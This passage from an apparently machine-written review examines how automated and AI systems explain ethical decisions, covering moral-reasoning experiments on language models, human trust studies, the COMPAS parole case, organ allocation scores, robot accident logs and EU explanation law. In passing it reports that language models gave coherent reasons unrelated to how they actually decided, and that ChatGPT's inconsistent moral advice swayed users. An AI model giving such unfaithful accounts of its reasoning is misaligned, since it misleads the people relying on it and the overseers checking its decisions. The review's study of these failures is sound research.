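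Steering could show whether a stated theory was the reason for a model's verdict, because it changes the activations while the model is writing. Huang and colleagues added a direction associated with consistent utilitarian reasoning, then compared the models' accuracy on questions where their original reasoning had kept to one theory with their accuracy on questions where it had switched. Qwen's advantage on the first group grew from 2.8 to 4.0 points, while Llama's fell from 1.3 points to −0.2. The comparison is uncertain because the steered models ran in a compressed form and the unsteered ones did not. The results suggest that steering had some effect, but not that a stated theory was the reason for a particular verdict.

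Hosseini and colleagues looked for causes in the models' written reasoning about the kidney cases. In 279 trials, a model rated B highly responsible and still chose the lottery. A keyword program found that in 97% of these trials, the written reasoning mentioned B's responsibility but set it aside for the sake of fairness. They take this as evidence of a reasoned commitment rather than a reflex left by training. The written reasoning is not enough to show this, because a model trained to avoid anything that looks like discrimination might choose the lottery first and argue for its fairness afterwards.

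Two of their other results are more informative, because they come from changing the question:

- When B knew the risks of the habit, models gave the kidney to A in 24.2% of trials. When B had no way of knowing, they did so in 7.5%. Facts about blame therefore affected some of the choices, even though the typical explanation was that blame should not count.
- When the allocation question stood alone, without the other questions and scenarios in the same conversation, random choices fell from 83% to 64%. The earlier conversation influenced the outcome, and an explanation that mentioned only fairness would leave this out.

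Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed moral dilemmas more systematically. In one, the only way to save hostages from a gang is to kill its leader. They rewrote 302 such dilemmas to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace strangers with family. They gave each version to 22 models 60 times, varying the wording and the order of the options.

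Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were strict about rules in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people shifted too, but for somewhat different reasons:

| Change to the dilemma | Shift among people, in points |
|---|---|
| Strangers become family | 12.2 |
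| Suffering described vividly | 10.5 |
| Benefits spelled out | 8.3 |

Most models responded most strongly to the benefits. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicted whether the same changes influenced both. GPT-4o-Mini agreed with people on 65% of the originals and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B on only 35%, but OpenHermes's shifts were closer to people's when the change concerned benefits or suffering.

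Many people think that family ties should count, so these shifts are not necessarily inconsistencies. Nor do they show that the models misreported their reasons, because Sauter and Schirmer measured only the models' choices. But the experiment includes a known influence on the choice, which most studies of moral explanations lack. A researcher could take the cases in which family ties changed a model's answer and check whether its reasoning mentions those ties. This test would work like the hint test, except that people might reasonably want to defend or contest the influence.

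## Studies of people who receive the explanations

The experiments so far measure how closely an explanation matches a system, but not how people respond to the explanation. To study this, researchers ask people to predict what the system will do next, rate how well they understand it, or say how much they trust it and approve of its decision. These measures can diverge. Someone may feel that they understand a robot but predict its behavior badly, or predict its behavior well but strongly object to it.

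### Predicting a robot's next verdict

Krarup and colleagues tested their planner's explanations on people recruited online. Participants first read the trolley problem. They then read a robot's verdict on pulling the lever, with a reason based on one of the planner's three principles. In the contrastive version, they also read its verdict on refraining:

| Principle | Verdict on pulling | Added in the contrastive version |
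|---|---|---|
| Deontology | permissible, because pulling a lever is not inherently bad | refraining is permissible too, because doing nothing is not inherently bad |
| Utilitarianism | permissible, because saving five lives is better than saving one | refraining is impermissible, because saving one life is worse than saving five |
| Do-no-harm | impermissible, because the man's action would cause the one death | refraining is permissible, because the man's action would not cause the five deaths |

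All participants then read a new case in which a man on a bridge can save five people only by pushing a very heavy stranger onto the track. They rated how likely the robot was to conclude that pushing is ethical, that not pushing is, that both are, or that neither is. Krarup and colleagues analysed the answers of 245 people, after excluding 55 who finished in under 3 minutes or took more than 30.

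People's predictions followed the stated principle. Compared with people who had read either of the other reasons, those who had read the utilitarian reason thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing and less likely to approve of refraining. They cannot just have copied the robot's first verdict, because deontology and utilitarianism both permitted pulling the lever but led to different predictions about the bridge. They also cannot have relied only on their own moral views, because their predictions varied with what they had read about the robot.

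This is good evidence that one sentence can teach people what kind of principle a robot follows, but weaker evidence that they could predict the robot's verdicts in general. The deontological reason was only that pulling a lever is not inherently bad. To predict that the robot would forbid pushing a man, participants had to assume that it counts pushing as bad, which in the planner depends on a number that the designer assigns. They presumably relied on their own sense of right and wrong, and their predictions were correct because Krarup and colleagues also took deontology to forbid pushing. People's predictions might be much worse for a robot whose designer had chosen unusual values.

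The contrastive wording added no significant benefit, although the paper's introduction says that it helps in some circumstances. The two largest differences narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. With the contrastive wording, people who had read the do-no-harm reason were more likely to think that the robot would permit refraining (p = 0.065). If real, this would be an improvement, because only the contrastive version mentioned refraining. People who had read the deontological reason were more likely to think that the robot would permit neither option (p = 0.07). That would be a worse understanding, because the extra sentence had told them that doing nothing is not inherently bad.

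With only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Krarup and colleagues also suggest that people supply the contrast themselves when they read a plain reason. Either way, the result is weak evidence against contrastive explanations of decisions like the kidney allocation. B wants to know what would have changed the decision, while the participants had to apply a principle to a new case.

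### Feeling that one understands

Kasenberg and colleagues asked people to rate their own understanding instead of testing it. They showed 89 people one of three versions of written conversations with the shopping robot. In the full version, the robot answered in ordinary English and named the rules that an alternative would have broken. Another version had the same content but stated the rules in something close to logical notation. In the vague version, the robot said only that the alternative would have broken more important rules. Participants rated three statements on a five-point scale. The second column of the table gives the share of the variation in ratings that the version accounts for.

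| Statement | Share of variation | Full version against notation | Full version against vague version |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand what the robot is trying to communicate | 25% | p < 0.001 | p < 0.001 |
| I understand how the robot makes decisions | 28% | p < 0.001 | p = 0.001 |
| I trust its ability to obey norms in a principled way | 12% | p = 0.004 | p = 0.060 |

The full version got the highest ratings on all three statements, but it did not score significantly higher than the vague version on trust. Kasenberg and colleagues still count their hypothesis about trust as confirmed. The comparison with the vague version is also hard to interpret, because the full version let the human in the conversation ask follow-up questions and was therefore longer. People may have responded to the extra detail in general rather than to the rules.

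The comparison with the notation is cleaner because only the wording differed. The notation was slightly closer to the robot's actual rules than the English, which dropped words such as "eventually". Yet for these readers, Kasenberg and colleagues found no significant difference between stating the rules in notation and giving a vague assurance that did not state them.

A person can agree with the statement "I understand how the robot makes decisions" without understanding how it does. Nobody asked the participants to predict what the robot would do if it had more money or was in a shop with three items.

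### Readable models and opaque ones

Advocates of interpretable models usually assume that people will understand these models better than others. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested this assumption in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), using two surveys of 168 people each. In the first, people who worked in education learned about a system that flags students at risk of failing so that a school can offer them tutoring. In the second, people who worked in real estate learned about a system that flags expensive houses for a visit by the tax assessor.

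Each participant saw one opaque model and one interpretable one. The opaque model was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. Some participants also saw SHAP values for it. The interpretable model was either a single decision tree, shown as a diagram, or a linear formula. For each model, participants had to predict its output for one student or house and name the feature that had the most influence on its outputs overall.

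On average, people did about as well with the opaque models as with the interpretable ones, with no significant difference on either task in either survey. But they found the interpretable models significantly more confusing, and in the housing survey they also felt they understood those models less. The paper's discussion reports no difference on any of its four measures, but its own statistics on confusion contradict this.

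The type of model mattered more than whether it was interpretable. The tree diagram was a poor guide to which feature mattered most, because people tended to pick whatever was at the top of the tree or at the end of a branch. Of the 76 people who saw the tree for house prices, 30 chose one feature, 24 another and 20 a third, whereas 71 of the 84 who saw the linear formula chose the same feature. But the formula did little to help people predict the output for a particular house, perhaps because they had to do a calculation.

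There are several reasons not to conclude that opaque models are just as easy to understand:

- Everyone got a summary of how important each feature was overall, including people who saw the opaque model without SHAP values. The study compared a short summary with the same summary plus a diagram or formula.
- Each person attempted each task only once per model, so the measure is coarse, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the models are equal.
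- Some participants misread the question about importance and answered it for the student or house in front of them.
- The surveys took about nine or ten minutes on average. A decision tree allows someone to trace a case from top to bottom and arrive at the exact output. A rejected applicant or their lawyer might take the time to do this even if a survey participant would not.

The last point matters most for the definition of an interpretable model, which is one that a person can follow. Bell and colleagues measured whether people did follow such models in a few minutes, with nothing at stake. An interpretable model makes careful checking possible but evidently does not make a quick reading more accurate.

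About a third of the time, participants reported being confused by the model. In the education survey, confused people were worse at predicting the model's output, except for a group of 14 who saw the opaque model without SHAP values. Bell and colleagues suspect that too much information caused the confusion. That is plausible, but people who find such tasks difficult may be more confused and less accurate whatever they see.

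Bell and colleagues also found no direct trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding. The best opaque model and the best interpretable one differed in accuracy by about one percentage point in both surveys. But an opaque model did clearly better on one measure that matters to tax officials, who can inspect only a quarter of the houses. Of the quarter it ranked highest, 85% were expensive, compared with 78% for the best interpretable model. Participants did not see this opaque model. The survey used a random forest, which scored 78%, the same as the decision tree.

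### Justifying a decision that people reject

People may fully understand a decision and still think it was wrong. Somebody will always react this way when a robot has to break one norm to keep another. *Justifiability and AI* argued that a sound justification is enough for trust, and experiments can measure whether such a justification actually produces trust.

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in total, that compared justifications with explanations. An explanation gives the robot's reason for acting, while a justification also identifies the norms and values the action upheld. Suppose a care robot tells a patient's daughter about a fall that the patient wanted to keep private. The robot gives an explanation if it says, "I called her because my sensors detected a fall," and a justification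 if it says, "I called her because preventing a serious injury matters more than keeping the fall private."

Justifications reduced moral disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even when the person judging the robot directly disagreed with what it had done. The paper interprets this as people blaming the robot for breaking the particular norm while still crediting it with the ability to make trustworthy decisions in general.

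This is the best evidence available that giving a moral reason affects how people respond to a machine, because the sample is large and the later experiments replicated and extended the first. It supports the part of the case for justification that says people can accept a decision-maker whose decision they reject. However, the experiments compared justifications with explanations and did not compare true justifications with false ones. The racist judge who cites lack of remorse also offers a justification, and it would presumably work on anyone who did not know about the judge's other sentences.

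Other research suggests why a moral reason might help where a technical one does not. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) distinguishes moral trust, the belief that an agent is ethical and sincere, from capacity trust, the belief that it is reliable and capable. In the study's story, a runaway train is about to kill four miners, and a repairman asks a human or robot assistant whether to divert it towards one. The assistant recommends either diverting the train or leaving it alone.

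Moral trust averaged 4.5 for the human and 3.7 for the robot on a scale from 0 to 7, but capacity trust did not differ overall. If people doubt a robot's ethics more than its ability, explaining which value it was protecting addresses the doubt more directly than describing its sensors. *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf's laboratory study of robots that made mistakes, is consistent with this. It found that breaches of integrity mainly damaged moral trust, while failures of competence affected trust in the robot's performance.

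The assistant in the mining story gave no reasons, yet its advice had a large effect on trust. People gave an average overall trust rating of 4.7 to assistants who recommended diverting the train and 3.9 to those who recommended leaving it alone. They also blamed the robot assistant more than the human one, especially for recommending inaction, when the average blame ratings were 5.3 and 3.4 out of 10. A study that measures trust after an explanation therefore has to hold the decision constant, or it may measure approval of the decision instead.

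### Trust and performance

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, studied a robot that opens medicine bottles with safety caps. The task has no moral content, but the experiment is unusual because it measured how much each part of the robot's software contributed both to its performance and to people's trust. The robot learned from 64 human demonstrations and had two components:

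- A symbolic planner learned which sequences of actions, such as grasp, push and twist, tend to open a bottle.
- A neural network learned to choose the next action from the forces on the gripper.

A third program combined the outputs of the other two. The robot made 31 attempts at each of five bottles. The combined system did significantly better than either component alone, and the components did not differ significantly from each other.

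The researchers then showed 150 people two videos of the robot, one in which it opened a bottle and one in which it failed. One group saw only the videos. The others also saw the planner's steps in real time, a display of the forces on the gripper, both displays together, or a written summary at the end. Participants rated their trust in the robot's ability to open a bottle, from 0 to 100. They then watched new videos without any explanation and predicted the robot's next action from eight possibilities. The table shows how much each group exceeded the group without an explanation, in standard deviations calculated from the reported test statistics:

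| Explanation | Trust | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Both displays | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Planner's steps | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Forces on the gripper | not significant | not significant |
| Written summary | not significant | 0.55 |

Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the components whose explanations people trust most are not necessarily those that contribute most to performance. The display of forces did not build trust, although the network behind it performed better than the planner on the bottle with the most difficult cap. But the divergence is modest, since neither component was clearly better when averaged over all the bottles, and the system that combined them scored highest on both performance and trust.

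Two other results are at least as important for explaining ethical decisions. The written summary improved people's predictions without significantly raising their trust, so better understanding does not always bring more trust. People who saw the planner's steps became more confident in the robot's ability, although every group saw it succeed once and fail once. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that the display gave a sense of a robot actively making rational decisions. They did not compare the trust ratings with the robot's success rate, so it is unclear whether the extra confidence was justified.

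People also seem to respond to whether a reason is plausible for the speaker. *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, by Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, describes studies in which a person or a robot offers someone a cookie with $2. Without a sufficient explanation, people imagine hidden risks or bad intentions. In the earlier studies, the robot explained that it had eaten cookies with friends, which Lebrun and colleagues considered implausible for a robot. According to the title, plausible explanations reduce the suspicion. This response is reasonable, but it rewards designers for choosing a believable reason, even if it is not the real one.

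### Changing people's minds

A language model can produce a plausible moral argument for almost any conclusion. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, measured how often such arguments change people's minds. They tested 130 people in Japan, 56 aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83, in five steps:

1. Participants judged whether it was appropriate to sacrifice one person to save five, in the trolley case and in the bridge case. They answered on a six-point scale and said how confident they were.
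2. The experimenter reminded them of their answer.
3. They watched a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite answer, from five different perspectives and without emotional appeals.
4. They read the argument aloud.
5. They judged the case again.

In the trolley case, 32% of participants moved to the other side of the scale, as did 37% in the bridge case. Older people were somewhat more likely to reverse their judgement, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). People who had found the decision difficult were more likely to reverse it in both cases, and those with little confidence in their first answer were more likely to do so in the trolley case. Neither general trust in AI nor experience of using language models made a significant difference.

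The result on trust matters for safeguards because a warning that AI can be wrong might lower people's general trust in it without making them harder to persuade. Tamura and colleagues think participants judged the argument itself instead of relying on their attitude to AI.

The researchers had prepared an argument for each side and showed each participant the one that opposed their answer, so the arguments did not report any decision. At the end, the researchers explained this and said that the AI had not found anyone's judgement to be wrong. About a third of participants had therefore changed their answer because of reasons chosen to oppose it. A program would have given them the opposite reasons if they had answered differently, and the recording gave them no way to discover this.

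The arguments did not necessarily fool the participants. Both dilemmas have serious considerations on each side, and the quality of an argument does not depend on who produced it or why. Tamura and colleagues say that they cannot distinguish sensible reconsideration from undue influence, because neither case has an agreed right answer.

The figure of one third probably also overstates the effect of the arguments. The study had no group that judged the cases twice without reading an argument. In the earlier kidney experiments, people departed from their usual answer to a hard pair 12% to 14% of the time without any persuasion. A move from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as a reversal, so some of the changes may have been small. Participants also had to read the argument aloud in front of an experimenter who had just reminded them of their answer, and some may have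 felt they ought to reconsider.

The study also did not include arguments from a person, so it cannot show that language models are especially persuasive. Tamura and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues that found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between people and language models. But real users can argue back and forth with a model, which may make it more persuasive than a recording.

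Tamura and colleagues also describe research by Landes and colleagues, who propose that people receiving moral advice from AI look for inconsistencies or obvious mistakes and, if they find none, defer to an answer that seems good enough. This check would catch a reason that contradicts the recommendation, but not a coherent reason that had nothing to do with how the system decided, which is the failure language models showed in the hint experiments.

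### Relying on explained advice

Over-reliance means following wrong advice. To measure it, researchers need cases in which the advice is wrong and they know the right answer, so most of the evidence comes from factual decisions. Bell and colleagues summarise several studies, including a field experiment by Zejnilović and colleagues (2021) in which explanations of a model's output made users more confident but had a negligible effect on the quality of their final decisions. In a related study of an employment service, users preferred a system with explanations that made no sense to them over the same system with no explanations. Other researchers found that explanations can create a false sense of trust.

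Explanations that raise confidence without improving decisions are a problem for someone like the intensive-care clinician, who has to notice errors. If explanations make right and wrong predictions equally convincing, the clinician will follow more of both. But people can also rely too little on advice. The participants who judged hotel reviews mostly ignored a system that was much more accurate than they were, so a designer cannot assume that too much trust will be the main danger in a new setting.

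Over-reliance is hard to define for moral decisions. If a hospital committee changes its mind about allocating a kidney after reading a model's reasons, no later test result will show whether it should have. Researchers can still check whether people follow inconsistent advice. Krügel and colleagues (2023), cited by Tamura and colleagues, report that ChatGPT gives inconsistent moral advice and that this advice influences users' judgements. If a source gives opposite answers to the same question, either at least one answer is wrong or the question is close enough that the source should have presented it as close.

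### Faithfulness and human response together

The explanations in these experiments were all faithful by design. Krarup and colleagues used reasons that followed from the planner's principles, all three of Kasenberg and colleagues' versions were true of the shopping robot, and Edmonds and colleagues displayed the robot's actual internal states. None of the experiments compared people's responses to a faithful explanation and an equally convincing false one, so the results cannot show whether false explanations would have worked just as well.

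Bell and colleagues came closest to connecting the two questions, because they checked people's predictions against the output of real models. This tests whether people understood the system, and an unfaithful explanation should make their predictions less accurate. But the study did not measure whether the SHAP values were faithful, and as far as anyone knew, the explanations of both the opaque and the interpretable models were truthful. The arguments in Tamura and colleagues' study did not explain an actual decision, so the question of faithfulness did not apply to them.

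The missing experiment would be easy to run with a system whose rules are known. Using the three-point kidney rule, researchers could tell some participants that A won because A had waited longer, and show others the actual points. Both groups would rate their trust in the hospital and predict the result if A had waited only 5 years. If the groups trusted the hospital equally but only the second predicted a tie, that would show directly that people's trust does not depend on whether the explanation is faithful. Researchers could run the same test on more realistic decisions with the benefit rules that Arunkumar used, and could include explanations that are true but useless as well as false ones.

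### What hypothetical cases leave out

Many of these studies asked people to judge a story about strangers, and some participants do not accept the story. Of the 370 people who read about the robot assistant in the mine, 38.9% said that a robot is not a meaningful target of blame. Starr and colleagues excluded them, along with people who did not think that giving advice deserved blame or who divided the blame between the assistant and the repairman, which left between 142 and 154 participants. The results therefore apply only to people who are willing to blame a robot.

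Studies in which people read an explanation once also cannot show its effect after weeks of use. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020), people supervised a robot over repeated trials while doing another task. An explanation increased trust at first, but people who received none eventually trusted the robot just as much. The participants' survey answers did not reveal the changes in trust that their behaviour showed. Every study here that relies on ratings, including the experiments on justification, may miss such changes, since people may not know how far they trust a machine until they have to decide whether to keep watching it.

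Trust in one task may not carry over to another. In an article about the bottle experiment for a general audience, Edmonds and Zhu describe the move from "I trust the robot to do X" to "I trust the robot" as a challenge for future research. For example, someone who trusts a hospital's system to predict survival has not necessarily agreed to let it choose between patients.

The people in these studies also had little at stake. Neither the teachers in Bell and colleagues' survey nor the participants who judged the trolley and bridge cases had any connection to the people affected. An observer who disagrees with a robot's choice may be satisfied to learn which value it upheld. B, who did not get the kidney, might examine the same justification much more closely, or might reject it however good it was. Asking people about decisions that affect someone else cannot show which of these reactions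 B would have.

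## Evidence from deployed systems and the law

People who have lost something because of an automated score have more reason to examine it than survey participants do. They may also find that a company keeps the method secret or that a clerk entered the wrong data, problems that most experiments leave out. Field evidence comes mainly from scoring systems. When they wrote *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in laboratories. Field cases usually become known because somebody complained, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

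### A parole score with a wrong answer in it

Rebecca Wexler's *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017) describes how a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez in July 2016, although he had not broken a prison rule for a decade. He had gone to prison as a teenager for his part in a fatal armed robbery. The board said it was concerned about his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct, which is separate from the score for reoffending. Neither the board nor Rodríguez knew how COMPAS calculated the score, because its maker, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret.

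The mistake was in question 19, which asks whether the prisoner appears "to have notable disciplinary issues". The evaluator had ticked "yes" instead of "no". Rodríguez worked out how much this mattered by comparing his form with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his on every question except 19. Then the prison reassessed another man, changing only that answer from "yes" to "no", and that man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. Changing one input and rerunning is the most dependable test of an opaque model, but Rodríguez had to rely on the prison happening to do this for someone else.

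The prison's rehabilitation coordinator agreed in writing that the answer should be changed before Rodríguez's next hearing, but nobody changed it. In January 2017, Rodríguez went before the board with the same high score, and this time it granted him parole.

A second article by Wexler, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017), says that Rodríguez could not explain the error's effect without the weights, or persuade anyone to correct it. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) also says that he could not show that the error had affected his score. That claim is hard to reconcile with the coordinator's letter, though all three accounts are consistent with the prison never correcting the score. The other man's result was strong evidence about question 19, but it did not prove what Rodríguez's score would have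 been, since the effect of one answer can depend on the others.

With a published formula, Rodríguez could have recalculated his score as soon as he noticed the error. He could also have seen how much weight the evaluator's opinion carried compared with his official disciplinary record, which COMPAS counted separately. He had noticed that some men who had been violent within the past two years had low misconduct scores because their evaluators had ticked "no".

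The formula would not have shown that his "yes" was wrong, because that depended on his record. Readable scores are also vulnerable to bad data. Rudin and colleagues describe a defendant in California who killed a bystander after a court released him before trial. Someone had mistyped his criminal history into a very simple scoring system. A formula also could not have made the prison keep its promise to Rodríguez. The coordinator already accepted that the answer was wrong, but no procedure forced anyone to correct it.

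A readable score would not have fully explained the board's decision either, since the board reached opposite decisions six months apart with the same score in front of it. San Quentin News' *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability* similarly reports that in a 2023 Vera Institute of Justice review of 168 hearing transcripts, most of the people denied parole had low COMPAS scores. When people make the final choice, a faithful explanation of the score can still explain their decision poorly.

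According to ProPublica, a new Louisiana law transfers much of the parole board's authority to a tool called TIGER, which scores prisoners on factors they cannot change and does not count their efforts at rehabilitation. A faithful explanation of a TIGER score could help a prisoner find a data error or campaign against the law, but not earn a better score.

### What secrecy does to outside checks

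Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to establish what a system does. ProPublica had earlier analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that Black defendants got higher scores even after it adjusted for age, sex and criminal history. ProPublica assumed that each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount, which is also how Northpointe's documentation described the effect of age.

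Rudin and colleagues tested this assumption by looking at the lowest raw score at each age, which should belong to people with almost no other risk factors. If the documentation was right, these scores would lie on a straight line, but they fell by about 0.056 per year up to age 33, by 0.032 up to age 50, and by 0.021 after that. After they subtracted this curve from the scores, adding race hardly improved their predictions of the remainder. With one method, the typical error fell only from 0.520 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS may depend little on race beyond race's links with age and criminal history.

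ProPublica's statistical model was in effect a surrogate for COMPAS, so it could have matched the scores using a different feature from the one COMPAS uses. The reconstruction by Rudin and colleagues is also uncertain. They had none of the answers used in two of the five subscales, and they acknowledge that only the designers could confirm their account. Publishing the formula would show whether it uses race directly, but people could still disagree about whether the scores were fair.

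Defendants have met the same obstacle in court. Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to six years in prison, suspected that his sex had raised his COMPAS score. The state's Supreme Court treated COMPAS as a protected trade secret and refused him access to it (Chan, 2024). Even if a sound justification is enough, Loomis needed to know whether a possibly forbidden feature had affected his score.

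Wexler's *Life, Liberty, Trade Secrets* argues that a special privilege for trade secrets in criminal cases is harmful, ahistorical and unnecessary. In her view, trade secret law exists to stop competitors from copying a product, not to keep evidence from defendants. Judges in civil cases often order companies to share secrets under a protective order, which penalises anyone who leaks them, and she thinks criminal courts should do the same.

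Her best evidence that companies can survive disclosure comes from software that matches DNA samples. The maker of TrueAllele says showing defendants its code would ruin the company. The makers of STRmix, its main rival, let defendants see the code under a protective order, and they claim 54% of the US market. Disclosure can also expose problems. When a federal judge ordered New York City to hand over the code of its own DNA program, expert witnesses found an undisclosed function that probably favoured prosecutors.

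Disclosure helps most when a system is opaque only because it is secret. COMPAS is probably simple enough that an expert could follow it if its weights were public. A defendant given the billions of weights in a large language model would still need to run experiments to find out why it gave a particular answer.

### Published points for organs

The United States allocates donated organs under published rules, so patients there have an advantage that Rodríguez lacked. In March 2023, its transplant network introduced a new score for lungs, with a maximum of 100 points:

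| What the score counted at its launch | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 |
| Being hard to match because of blood type, antibodies or height | 15 |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10 |

If a hospital forgot to record that a patient had once donated a kidney, the patient would lose 5 points and could prove it from the rules. The points in the first two rows are harder to check because they come from statistical models of survival, but the models' formulas are also public.

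Publishing the rules does not establish that the weights are right. The previous lung score gave the risk of dying without a transplant twice as much weight as survival afterwards, while the new one weights them equally. A patient who would have ranked first under the old weights could fully understand the new ones and still object. The network asked patients, doctors and members of the public to compare the competing goals, much as researchers do when they model people's judgements about kidneys. Their answers give the weights some legitimacy, but people who disagree with the majority can still argue against them.

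A public formula can also have a serious fault that goes uncorrected for years. Kidney patients in the United States earn points for waiting, and many begin to accumulate waiting time once their kidney function, as estimated from a blood test, falls far enough. A widely used formula gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same test result, which could delay the start of their waiting time. The network banned race-based formulas in 2022 and then had hospitals credit affected patients with the time they had lost. Because the formula was published, hospitals could recalculate when each patient would have qualified. But publication alone was not enough to get the fault corrected, since the formula had been public for many years before the network acted.

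### A flight recorder for robots

Investigators can recalculate the result of a points system from the patient's file, but a robot's surroundings change within seconds, so they can't reconstruct what it detected unless it kept a record. In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and autonomous vehicles carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record sensor data, motor commands and relevant internal decisions, each with the time. Winfield and colleagues consider accident investigation part of the governance that ethical machines would need before real-world use.

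Suppose a care robot fails to call for help after someone falls. An investigator could use the recording to narrow down the fault:

1. Match the recorded times with what witnesses remember.
2. Check whether the sensors registered the fall.
3. Check whether the program classified it as a fall, and which responses it considered.
4. Check whether the robot carried out the response it selected.

If the program recognised the patient's fall but didn't call for help because it ranked privacy higher, the investigator has found an ethical choice that someone can defend or change. The ranking did not affect the outcome if the camera never saw the patient.

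Investigators have already used a vehicle's own records in this way, although the recorder did not follow Winfield and Jirotka's design. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found from the car's data that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, then variously classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian.

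Investigators needed more than that sequence to explain the crash. They learned from the software's design that it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it changed her classification, so it could not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. The designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, a fact that the software's record of Herzberg could not have revealed.

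A log is evidence for an explanation. Investigators can use it to rule out false accounts, such as a claim that the sensors never detected Herzberg, but they still have to establish which recorded events affected what the car did. If the company keeps the exact version of the software, they can change one recorded input, replay the log, and see whether the car brakes. For a large neural network, this test will often be more informative than a record of its internal numbers, which few people could interpret.

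### The European ruling of 2025

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on automated credit assessment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case concerned a customer whom Dun & Bradstreet had assessed. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so it was hard to see why a phone company had refused her a €10 contract. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet infringed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, by not giving her meaningful information about the logic involved in its assessment. Another Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

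The CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) requires explanations to be both faithful and intelligible. The company must describe the procedure it "actually applied", so it cannot offer a general account of credit scoring, or a good reason that played no part in the decision. The judgment's official keywords include verifying the accuracy of the information provided. The explanation must also take a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", as quoted in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, a federation of consumer groups.

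For decisions covered by the ruling, the law is therefore closer to Vredenburgh's position than to the view that a sound justification is enough. But the Court's requirement does not specify how faithful an explanation must be, so it is unclear whether a company could rely on a surrogate that matches its model in 95% of cases. The counterfactual explanations the Court suggested may not always be sufficient, since they can be true without describing how the company used a customer's data.

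A court or data protection authority, not the company, decides how far trade secrets can limit what the customer sees. The Court of Justice of the European Union also held that national law may not impose a general rule denying access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Loomis had no comparable assurance that someone independent would examine the formula on his behalf. The court may still see details that the European customer does not.

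### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation, which extends to decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include systems for credit scoring and emergency patient triage. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the deployer, the organisation using the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An explanatory recital, reproduced by SpringLex, describes the right as applying to decisions "based mainly upon the output".

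This wording expressly requires intelligibility, but faithfulness only by implication. An organisation that misstated the system's role would presumably not have given a meaningful explanation. But the article does not clearly require the organisation to explain how the system calculated its output. A bank might tell an applicant that a loan officer relied mainly on a low score and partly on their short employment history, without explaining why the score was low. BEUC wants official guidelines to address this by applying the GDPR ruling's idea of meaningful information to Article 86. It also notes that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR already gives a right to an explanation.

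The Act's amended timetable does not make clear when Article 86 takes effect. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the timetable, which has a general start date of 2 August 2026 and does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so the right formally applies already. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for the systems in Annex III until 2 December 2027, including the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk. Because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, a lender could argue that the right has no practical effect until that date. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

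The amended Act generally covers a high-risk system already in use before the main rules begin only if its design later changes significantly. Someone refused credit by an old, unchanged system may therefore have to rely on the GDPR. Older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

Article 86 does not mention trade secrets, but it allows exceptions and restrictions under other EU or national laws. It also places the duty to explain on the deployer, which may have bought the system from a company that keeps the method secret. The deployer could then be in the same position as the New York parole board, which could say that the score had worried it but not how COMPAS had produced the score.
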